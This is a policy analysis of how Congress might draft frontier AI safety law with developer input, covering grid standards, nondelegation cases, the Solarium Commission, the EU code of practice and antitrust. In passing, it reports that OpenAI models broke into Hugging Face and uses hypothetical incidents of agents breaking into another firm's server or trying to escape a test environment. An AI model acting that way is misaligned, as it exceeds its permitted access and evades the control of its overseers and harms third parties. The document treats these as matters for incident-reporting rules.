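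FERC may approve a standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest", according to the U.S. Code (2014). It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on a standard's effect on competition. If FERC is dissatisfied, it sends the standard back to NERC. It cannot rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to write or change a standard to address a specific subject. Companies that break a standard in force can be fined, and the 2005 law set the maximum at $1 million a day.

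In its first major decision, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), FERC approved 83 of the industry's 107 proposed standards. It told NERC to improve 56 of those 83 but let them take effect in the meantime. Companies therefore had enforceable rules within two years of the law's passage.

The arrangement caused trouble when FERC wanted something the industry did not. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an article in the Energy Law Journal, reports that FERC found NERC was carrying out its directives too slowly or not at all. In 2010 FERC ordered NERC to change its procedures so that members could not use their votes to avoid a directive. When FERC refused to suspend that order, it said companies could still object by contributing their expertise while NERC drafted the standard, commenting on FERC's proposals and asking FERC to reconsider.

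Winter preparation took even longer. After severe cold cut power in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, NERC issued voluntary guidance to power plants. Ten years later a worse storm left millions of Texans without power, and more than 200 people died. In February 2023 FERC approved a standard that required plants to prepare for extreme cold, but told NERC to strengthen it. NERC submitted a new version a year later. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP–012–2 and Directing Modification* (2024) approved that version and again required changes.

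A regulator with the power to write the text could have made those changes itself in 2023, though it might also have made mistakes that the plants' engineers would have caught. The industry's record before 2021 is harder to defend, because the industry already knew about the problem and had chosen guidance over a rule.

Parts of this model could work for frontier AI test procedures. The ban on deferring to industry about competition would be especially useful, because a few large developers could otherwise write standards that suit their own products. FERC's 2007 approach is also worth copying. A new AI regulator could approve imperfect standards at once and order improvements, so that developers would have rules to follow while the details were debated.

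However, power companies have a reason to want strict standards that mostly doesn't apply to AI developers. Their grids are connected, so one careless company can black out its neighbors. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no rival developer's systems failed as a result. Rivals' reputations may have suffered somewhat, but they may also have gained customers. Many power companies can also recover the cost of a new standard through the rates regulators let them charge, while an AI developer that delays a model to run more tests may lose business.

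A balance of interests would also be harder to achieve. Hundreds of organizations can vote on NERC's standards, including large customers that lose money in blackouts. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a body that gave each of them a vote would need many members from outside the industry to balance them. NERC spent more than three years on winter standards after the Texas storm, and a similar process would struggle to keep pace with new AI models.

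### What the Constitution forbids

The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, and the courts have limited how far Congress can pass that power to others. The courts have been strictest when Congress passes it to a private company or group.

The main cases date from the New Deal. A 1933 law let the president give legal force to codes of conduct that industry associations had adopted, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Schechter Poultry* (1935). A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Court rejected a law under which most of the large coal producers could agree on working hours that would bind the rest. But in 1940 it upheld a revised coal law, because producers could only propose prices and a federal commission decided.

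The Court returned to the subject in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. A private company prepares the financial estimates that the FCC uses to set each contributor's share, as Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) explains. A nonprofit, Consumers' Research, argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power, and that the FCC had then passed that power to the private company.

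Three judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no unlawful private delegation because the company was "wholly subordinate" to the FCC, according to *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2025), a Harvard Law Review article. The full Fifth Circuit then ruled that the two transfers of power were unconstitutional in combination, even if neither was on its own. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling six to three, holding that the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and used the company "only for non-binding advice", according to the summary in SCOTUSblog's *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers’ Research* (2025).

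Congress can safely let AI developers advise an agency, and negotiated rulemaking poses little constitutional risk because the agency still issues the rule. The grid model's constitutionality is less certain because NERC does more than supply estimates. It writes standards that FERC cannot edit. FERC has a strong argument that it still makes the decision, since no standard takes effect without its approval and it can refuse one on broad public-interest grounds, but the 2025 ruling did not settle that question.

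Congress had the same problem with horse racing. It let a private authority write safety and anti-doping rules that the Federal Trade Commission could reject only if they were inconsistent with the law or with the commission's own rules. The Fifth Circuit struck down that arrangement in 2022. Congress then gave the commission the power to change the rules itself, and in 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking part of the law, though litigation continued. Congress could avoid much of the risk of a similar ruling on an AI law by letting the regulator edit an industry standard as well as return it.

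A law would be much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge if it bound developers to whatever standard an industry group later adopted, or if it let the largest developers vote on limits for their smaller rivals. The Supreme Court rejected something close to the second arrangement in *Carter Coal*.

None of these cases restricts who may draft a bill. If Congress passed a bill that OpenAI had written word for word, Congress would still be exercising its own power, and nobody could challenge the law on these grounds.

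### A commission that drafted bills

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in August 2018, in the annual defense act, to recommend a strategy against serious cyberattacks. Its 14 members included four legislators from both parties, four senior executive branch officials and six people from outside government. Most of the six were former officials or researchers, but one, Thomas Fanning, ran Southern Company, a large electric utility with an interest in cybersecurity rules.

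The commission came closer to joint drafting than the Senate forums of 2023 did, because its members had to agree on proposals and it turned many of them into bill text. The Senate Armed Services Committee received "a number of reforms, many in legislative format", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-458*. After the commission published its report in March 2020, its four legislators and their colleagues could offer the text as amendments. FCW (2020), a magazine about government technology, reported that the commission's legislators introduced dozens of amendments, and that both chambers included some in the bills they passed that July.

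Sources differ slightly on how many of the commission's recommendations became law. The commission prepared 52 legislative recommendations and proposed 34 amendments that year, of which 26 reached the final draft, according to coverage that Election Law Blog reposted. Its co-chairs also announced 26 successful recommendations in December 2020. A month later, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) put the total at 27 provisions based on 25 recommendations. Some recommendations needed more than one section of law. National Security Archive's *Cyberspace Solarium Recommendations in FY21 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020) lists four sections for the proposal to strengthen the federal cybersecurity agency.

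On any of these counts, Congress adopted about half of the commission's legislative recommendations within ten months of its report. Few of the commissions that Congress creates achieve as much. However, MSSP Alert's *U.S. National Defense Bill Features 77 Cybersecurity Provisions* attributes the other 50 cybersecurity provisions in that year's defense bill to congressional committees.

Putting the commission's proposals in the annual defense bill greatly helped them pass. Congress had passed a defense bill every year for about six decades, because it authorizes military programs and pay that few members want to hold up. A modest cyber proposal that would never get its own floor vote can pass as one of the bill's hundreds of sections. Three of the commission's four legislators also sat on the armed services committees that write the bill. President Trump vetoed the 2021 act over unrelated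 disputes, and Congress overrode him, by 81 votes to 13 in the Senate. A separate cybersecurity bill would have been very unlikely to win the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.

R Street credited the commission's success to its focus on legislation, its work with security experts in and out of government, and cooperation between parties, chambers and branches. That explanation is plausible, but the content of the proposals also helped. Many of the proposals that passed in 2021 reorganized the government or gave it new tasks. The best known created the White House post of National Cyber Director, which went to Chris Inglis, one of the commissioners.

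Proposals that would have placed heavier burdens on companies, or taken power from existing committees, did worse. Congress did not enact the commission's proposal to make companies that assemble software and hardware liable for damage when attackers exploit flaws the companies knew about and had not fixed. It also did not create the new cybersecurity committees the commission recommended for each chamber. It did pass another of the commission's proposals in March 2022, as part of a spending bill, which requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents.

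An AI commission could copy the Solarium Commission's mix of members and its practice of writing bill text. Placing its proposals in a defense bill would also give them some protection from a presidential veto, which matters while Trump opposes new rules. But committee leaders tend to drop provisions that are disputed enough to endanger the bill, and supporters of overriding state AI laws have already tried this route and failed. An AI safety law would also consist largely of duties on companies, and the Solarium Commission had the most difficulty with proposals of that kind.

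Seats for AI developers would also cause more trouble than Fanning's did. A few AI developers compete closely for the same customers nationwide, which Fanning's utility did not, so a developer with the only company seat could use it against its rivals. If five developers had seats on a 14-member commission, they would hold more than a third of the seats.

### The European Union's code of practice

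The EU's AI Act is the case closest in subject to these proposals. It places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced models. The act states many of these duties in general terms, so it calls for a code of practice explaining how to comply. The code has to fill the gap until European technical standards are ready, which is expected in August 2027 or later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

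The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, appointed independent experts rather than companies to chair four working groups and draft the code. One of the experts was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned of extreme risks from AI. Companies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics could comment in meetings or in writing. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

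Unlike the other groups, model developers attended separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission explains that they did so as the code's "main addressees", and that the workshops helped to inform each draft. The practical case for the workshops is that only developers could tell the chairs how a requirement would affect their work. But critics could not hear or answer what developers said there. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave large companies privileged access.

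The text changed in ways that suited developers. The second draft, from December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess. In the third, from March 2025, the chairs moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider. The final code keeps four risks on the compulsory list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. This narrowed the code, but it does not show that companies were behind the change, because someone mainly worried about catastrophe could have wanted the same focus.

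The chairs kept several demanding requirements. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to report the theft of a model's weights within five days and to have outside evaluators test their most advanced models. They can skip the outside tests if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. The July FRONTIER Act would set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a stolen model, and would not let a large developer skip its annual audit even if no auditor was available.

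The drafters finished on July 10, 2025, just over nine months after the first meeting and about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. That was much faster than the 835-day average for a negotiated rule in the United States, though the drafters were explaining duties that legislators had already spent years debating. The last stage was the least open. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* reported that the Commission planned to present the finished text, including previously undisclosed copyright provisions, at a workshop in early July.

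OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary and "not intended to impose new obligations".

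Meta must still comply with the law even though it refused to sign the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. For signers, the Commission concentrates on checking that they keep to the code. A company can therefore reject the code without blocking it for others, whereas on a committee that needs unanimity, one member's rejection blocks the text for everyone.

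The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance. By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short to judge whether signers keep their promises or whether Meta's alternative is weaker.

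Congress could adopt the drafting method fairly easily. Independent experts would write the code, developers would comment on successive drafts, and officials would decide whether the result was adequate. Congress could improve on the European version by publishing a record of any separate meetings with developers. But European companies and their American competitors had to comply with a law whether they liked the code or not, which gave them a reason to sign it. American developers would have no such reason until Congress passed a statute imposing duties that a code could explain.

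## Which body could do this work in the next Congress, and how could it be arranged?

Congress has to pass a statute before any code or standard can bind AI developers in the United States. Democrats take over on January 3, but by early December 2026 they had not decided which body would lead that work. Some members want a new House or Senate committee for AI, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers. Some leaders of the existing committees would rather keep the subject in their own committees. A bipartisan group in the House has started a caucus.

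| Body | Main backers | Could it send a bill to the floor? | Planned contact with companies | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House select committee | Some House Democrats; Jay Obernolte in 2025 | Only if the House gives it that power | None specified | Hakeem Jeffries has not ruled it out; some incoming committee leaders oppose it |
| Joint committee | Chris Van Hollen | Normally no | None specified | Van Hollen lost the race for Senate leader |
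| Senate select committee | John Hickenlooper, Ben Ray Luján, Ruben Gallego | Only if the Senate gives it that power | Hearings, in Luján's version | No decision |
| Existing committees | Ted Cruz and some incoming chairs | Yes | Hearings, private talks and subpoenas | Democratic chairs take over in January |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran, Don Beyer | No | Briefings from developers after incidents | Launched November 19 |

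### A House select committee

Obernolte, a Republican, told Axios (2025) in February 2025 that he was pushing for the House to set up a select committee on AI. He had just led the House AI task force, which had no power to write legislation, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*. Republican leaders did not create the committee. By September 2026, House Democrats were considering creating one if they won the election, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined to rule it out in October.

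Members usually settle such questions informally between the election and January. They then write the result into the rules package that the House adopts when it convenes, as National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* explains. The package needs only a simple majority, so Democrats could create the committee without Republican votes. They could also use the package to decide whether the committee may issue subpoenas and approve bills.

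House Democrats have twice set up select committees on climate change, another subject that falls under several committees. The first, in 2007, could hold hearings and issue subpoenas but could not approve bills. The second, in 2019, could not approve bills or issue its own subpoenas. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved a major climate bill that the House passed in 2009. A select committee on AI with the same limits could question developers and publish a draft law, but another committee would decide what happened to it.

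### Why committee leaders resist a new panel

Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a House select panel to protect their jurisdictions. A chair controls the committee's agenda and hearings, decides which bills reach a vote and usually can issue subpoenas, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). No House Democrat has chaired a committee since January 2023.

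Zoe Lofgren of California, for example, is about to lead the House science committee for the first time. She named AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. A new panel would take over part of her committee's subject just as she gains control of it.

Chairs also have better reasons than ambition to oppose a new panel. Their committees have staff who know the bills, while a new panel would spend its first months hiring staff and getting organized. Those months matter because National Law Review expects attention to move quickly to the 2028 presidential race. Cruz, the outgoing Senate Commerce chair, told the Associated Press that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

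The existing system's record, however, is an argument against relying on it. Obernolte and Trahan broke up their June draft because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the top Democrat on a House Oversight subcommittee, said at its April AI roundtable that he didn't "have faith in this institution" to put sensible guardrails in place, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

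A select committee would solve the problem of divided jurisdiction only if it could approve bills itself, and committee chairs have the most reason to oppose that version. A weaker committee would be easier to create, but it would add another step for legislation without removing any of the existing eight.

### The Senate proposals

In November, Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate's Democrats. He asked both for a select committee on AI, which WFTV said would "consolidate the conversation", and withheld his endorsement. He said of Congress that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything."

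Van Hollen replied that he supported the idea and that "we need a joint committee". A joint committee would need approval from both chambers, whereas a Senate select committee would need only the Senate's, though opponents could prolong the debate and force supporters to find 60 votes. A joint committee would spare developers from explaining the same incident twice and let both chambers start from the same facts. Neither committee would need the president's signature if it were created by an internal resolution.

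Schumer won on December 1 and has not said whether he supports a new committee. Before the vote, his spokeswoman said he was working closely with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda, which suggests he plans to work through them. Hickenlooper also lost his leverage once the race was over. Two future chairs were noncommittal in November. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders said only that AI had to be a priority whatever form the work took.

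Luján, the New Mexico Democrat who asked for a select committee in September, tried to reassure the chairs. He wrote that his version would "complement, not displace" the existing committees, according to Keith. He also argued that task forces, caucuses and working groups had helped members learn about AI but could not replace a permanent body that builds expertise. His committee would help with learning and coordination but would do less to get a bill passed, because that would remain the existing committees' job.

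### The existing committees and Cantwell's six principles

Unless leaders decide otherwise, the Senate Commerce Committee will handle most of a frontier safety bill. Its expected chair, Maria Cantwell of Washington, has published a framework of six principles. They include mandatory safety standards to be developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), independent audits before a model's release, and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

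Cantwell wants developers to report "material" incidents promptly. Crowell & Moring list four kinds she has in mind: an agent that escapes its developer's control, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, the breakdown of an important safeguard, and unsafe "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

Her plan would have a federal agency, NIST, write the standards. Companies could advise NIST and comment on its drafts, but officials would decide the wording. This would largely meet the main demand in the advocacy groups' September letter, which ARI published.

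It is also a change for Cantwell, who had earlier joined three other senators, including Hickenlooper and the Indiana Republican Todd Young, in sponsoring a bill to develop voluntary AI standards. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* quotes her praise for a process that "brings together private sector and government experts". A software trade association and two AI safety groups supported that bill. The trade association may be less keen on standards that carry penalties.

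Giving NIST the job would still leave companies with much influence. NIST has mostly written voluntary guidance, with a lot of help from industry, and has little experience enforcing rules. Its officials would need developers' knowledge of how to test a model, and they would hear from developers more often than from anyone else.

Another weakness of Cantwell's plan is that President Trump's appointees would oversee the standards until January 2029, because NIST answers to the Secretary of Commerce. An administration that opposes binding rules could write weak ones or miss its deadlines. Lofgren's committee is already looking at "more prescriptive" wording to stop agencies from withholding science money that Congress has approved. The same approach would suit an AI law. Congress could write minimum requirements into the statute that would take effect on a fixed date if NIST had not finished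 its own.

Any such bill needs at least four Republican votes in the Senate. Cantwell has worked with one likely candidate, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who helped host the 2023 forums. The two wrote to White House officials urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defense, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

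### The caucus

Of the new bodies, only the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus already exists. Whitesides and Beyer are Democrats from California and Virginia, and Moran is a Texas Republican. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among its 26 founding members. Adding these three brings the total to 29, including eight Republicans.

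The caucus has the most specific plans for meeting developers of any proposal for 2027. After a significant incident, it will "convene AI developers, technical experts, and government officials" to brief members and their staff and to identify possible policy responses, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). It also intends to develop bills, endorse existing ones, and give members who don't sit on the relevant committees a way to contribute.

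A caucus can hear from people faster than a committee because it can invite them to meet the next day, without scheduling a formal hearing. But it has no subpoena power, so the company at the center of an incident can decline to come or leave out the worst part. If it does come, it will be present when members first discuss how Congress should respond to the company's mistake. The caucus could reduce that problem by hearing the facts from everyone and then discussing remedies without the company.

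The caucus's main strength may be its membership. It includes Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act; all three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act draft; Ted Lieu, who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act; and Lofgren. A caucus cannot send a bill to the House floor, but it could get the sponsors of rival bills to agree on one text before Lofgren's committee takes it up.

### Five choices that matter more than the name of the body

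Either a select committee or a standing committee could publish every draft or bargain in private. How much power companies get depends mostly on arrangements like these, starting with who picks the participants.

The House Democrats' own AI commission shows how sensitive that choice is. Jeffries created the five-member group in December 2025 to prepare the party's AI agenda, and it planned regular briefings with industry, academics and civil society, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reported that the commission's members had received unusually large support from AI executives, investors and political committees. Leading the Future, the network that opposes strict AI rules, endorsed Gottheimer, and one of its major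 backers donated to Lofgren. Donations give outsiders a reason to distrust a guest list that the members draw up alone. They don't show what members will decide, though, and Lofgren was among those who asked companies in October to report incidents within 48 hours.

One way around this is to divide the power to choose members. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds have proposed a commission on AI and jobs in which party leaders from both chambers would appoint ten legislators, six of them chosen by the majority leaders if one party controls Congress. Those ten would then choose experts from outside government. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* gives the timetable as 45 days to fill the seats and 13 months to a final report. On that schedule, a safety commission created in early 2027 would report in early 2028, during a presidential campaign. Minority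 members of an ordinary House committee have a quicker safeguard, the right to call their own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, urge the Senate not to repeat Schumer's closed forums. They lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which objected to his private briefings in 2023. They point out that the commission on the September 11 attacks, to which Rotenberg testified, saw the value of public hearings even on matters of national security. That commission also interviewed more than 1,200 people in private. A committee on AI could do the same, questioning executives in public about what they want from the law and hearing in private about unfixed security holes.

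Hickok and Rotenberg also partly blame the closed meetings for the failure of AI bills in 2024. That is harder to show, because bills with public hearings failed too. Publishing drafts may matter more than opening meetings, since someone who missed a meeting can still compare two versions of a clause, see what changed, and object in time.

Legislators can write the first draft of the rules themselves and still draw on developers' knowledge. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people building the technology. He said any rules had to be "a partnership with the industry itself", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. The committee can gather developers' knowledge through comments, and if a company sends in wording, the committee can publish it beside its own.

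Equal access costs money because a consumer group or a ten-person startup can't send an engineer and two lawyers to every session, as a large developer can. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act lets an agency pay the expenses, including technical help, of participants who could not otherwise afford to take part, and Congress could set aside funds for the same purpose. A committee can also make access more equal at no cost by sending its draft to everyone on the same day and offering critics and small firms as much time with its drafters as it gives OpenAI or Google.

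The last choice is what happens if the participants can't agree. If failure means no law, anyone who prefers the status quo can preserve it by prolonging the talks. Congress tried to prevent this in 2011 by giving its joint committee on the deficit a November deadline, with automatic spending cuts to follow if it failed. The cuts were meant to be painful enough to force a deal, but the committee failed anyway, and they began in 2013. A safer default is one Congress could accept, such as a promise to mark up the chair's published draft on a fixed date, with or without the companies' support.

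Without an agreement, developers remain subject to state AI safety laws, which is already a problem for those that want one national standard. National Law Review expects Congress to be much less likely to override those laws under Democratic control. A developer that finds the state laws acceptable has less to lose by delaying an agreement.

### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law gives companies more freedom to ask the government for a rule together than to make one among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it largely does not apply to competitors who jointly petition the government. This protection is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt truckers. In *Pennington* (1965), large coal companies and the miners' union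 were accused of lobbying for a minimum wage that smaller mines could not afford. The Court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not break antitrust law, even when the aim is to eliminate competitors.

Frontier developers could therefore go to a select committee together and ask for a license that only they could afford. A startup that failed as a result could not normally sue them for asking. The exception for "sham" petitioning covers tactics such as filing baseless lawsuits to tie up a rival, but not sincere lobbying for a law that benefits the lobbyist. Antitrust law gives smaller firms little protection during the drafting, so their access to the process matters more.

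If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead agreed to slow development, for example by delaying their next models by six months, they would be limiting what they sell. Good intentions might not protect them from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that cheap work could lead to unsafe structures, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger.

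Having a speaker or president host the meeting would not give the companies antitrust immunity either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The Court said that informal approval gave them no immunity. The White House Accord is less exposed to this problem because it makes each company responsible for its own technology and does not set a common pace.

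Developers can already slow down on their own, and can usually share details of an attack so that others can defend themselves. The antitrust waiver that Sam Liccardo's group put on its list in September would matter mainly for joint commitments, such as a common limit on training runs or a promise not to release models above some capability level until they pass the same tests.

Congress could write an antitrust waiver narrowly or broadly. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats but does not permit them to fix prices or divide up markets. A 1984 law leaves research ventures open to antitrust lawsuits, but those that notify the government in advance owe a successful plaintiff only the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. A waiver for AI would also have to cover state antitrust laws, or a state attorney general could sue over an agreement that federal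 law allowed.

Congress can avoid the issue by having a regulator obtain limits from each developer separately, as the SAFE AI Act draft would allow. The companies would then have no agreement among themselves for a court to examine.

### A hypothetical example: reporting serious incidents within 48 hours

Suppose Congress wants to require frontier developers to report any serious incident to the Commerce Department within 48 hours of detecting it. Nearly everyone can support that requirement until someone defines "serious". One definition might cover only incidents that cause substantial harm outside the company. Another might cover any loss of control over a model and any failure of a critical safeguard, even if no one has been hurt. Three hypothetical incidents show how much these definitions differ.

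| Hypothetical incident | Definition based on harm | Definition based on loss of control or failed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another firm's server, and nobody knows for two weeks whether it did damage | No report until someone finds the damage | Report within 48 hours |
| The system that monitors test agents stops working for a week | No report | Report within 48 hours |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment and the safeguards stop it | No report | Unclear; depends on whether a blocked attempt counts |

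The broader definition includes early warnings, but the third incident shows its drawback. Companies could fairly object that if a developer runs thousands of agents, blocked attempts could be so common that the few important reports would get lost among them. Whether Congress then improves the definition or weakens it depends on who can answer that objection.

Suppose senators hold a closed forum and ask eight executives and a few academics whether companies should report serious incidents. Everyone agrees. An engineer from one developer describes the large number of blocked attempts, and an executive suggests limiting the duty to "incidents with real consequences". No one has a draft to check that wording against. A month later, the senators publish a summary recommending that companies report "significant incidents with demonstrated impact".

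The words "demonstrated impact" exclude the first two incidents from the duty, and the public can't tell who asked for that wording. The firm whose server the agent broke into might have explained that it needed to know at once, but nobody invited it. A closed session could also improve the definition. An executive might admit, with no reporters present, that her company's monitoring once failed for a week, and a senator might realize that the law should cover such failures. The improvement would survive only if the senator's staff wrote it down and put it in a bill.

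**A select committee could publish its drafts for comment.** Its staff would write a first draft based on Cantwell's four kinds of incident and post it for 30 days. A developer might propose adding "resulting in material harm to a third party". The committee would publish comments under their authors' names, so a security researcher could see the proposal and reply that victims of a break-in often take weeks to measure the harm. A small firm that builds on someone else's model might ask whether it has to report failures it cannot see.

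In the second draft, the staff side with the critics and reject the harm test, so developers must report unauthorized access to an outside system whether or not anyone has found damage. The staff accept the companies' point about blocked attempts and let developers report those as quarterly totals. They also specify that only the company that trained the model has to report.

Congress could still change the definition after it leaves the select committee. If the select committee cannot approve bills, its draft goes to a standing committee, where a member can offer the harm test again as an amendment. The two chambers could also change the wording when they settle their differences, leaving outsiders hardly any time to read it. A published record helps because reporters and members would recognize the phrase and know which company first proposed it.

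Under an industry standard with agency approval, Congress puts the 48-hour deadline in the statute but leaves the definition of "serious" to a standards body in which developers hold most of the votes. Their engineers produce a scale from 1 to 5, with detailed tests for each level and a list of the logs to keep, and it is clearer than what a congressional aide would have written. The body's members then vote that only levels 4 and 5 require a report and that each company will grade its own incidents. The company grades the break-in a provisional 3 until someone finds damage, so it does not have to report it before then.

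NIST can refuse to approve the standard. But if it can only send the standard back, the same members will revise it, and companies may have no duty to report anything in the meantime. The electric grid's winter standards took years to get through a similar process. Congress could prevent most of these problems if the statute listed incidents that always count as serious, let NIST edit the standard, and applied a temporary definition until NIST approved a permanent one.

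Companies also have less antitrust protection when they lobby a standards body than when they lobby Congress. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a private association's annual meeting with new members to vote down a proposal that would have approved plastic conduit. The Supreme Court denied them antitrust immunity, despite their argument that they were only trying to influence government because many states adopted the association's code as law. If large developers packed a vote on incident grading so that a rival's open model always scored 5 and their own scored 3, the rival could bring an antitrust suit. The developers could ask a Senate committee for the same scale with little risk of one.
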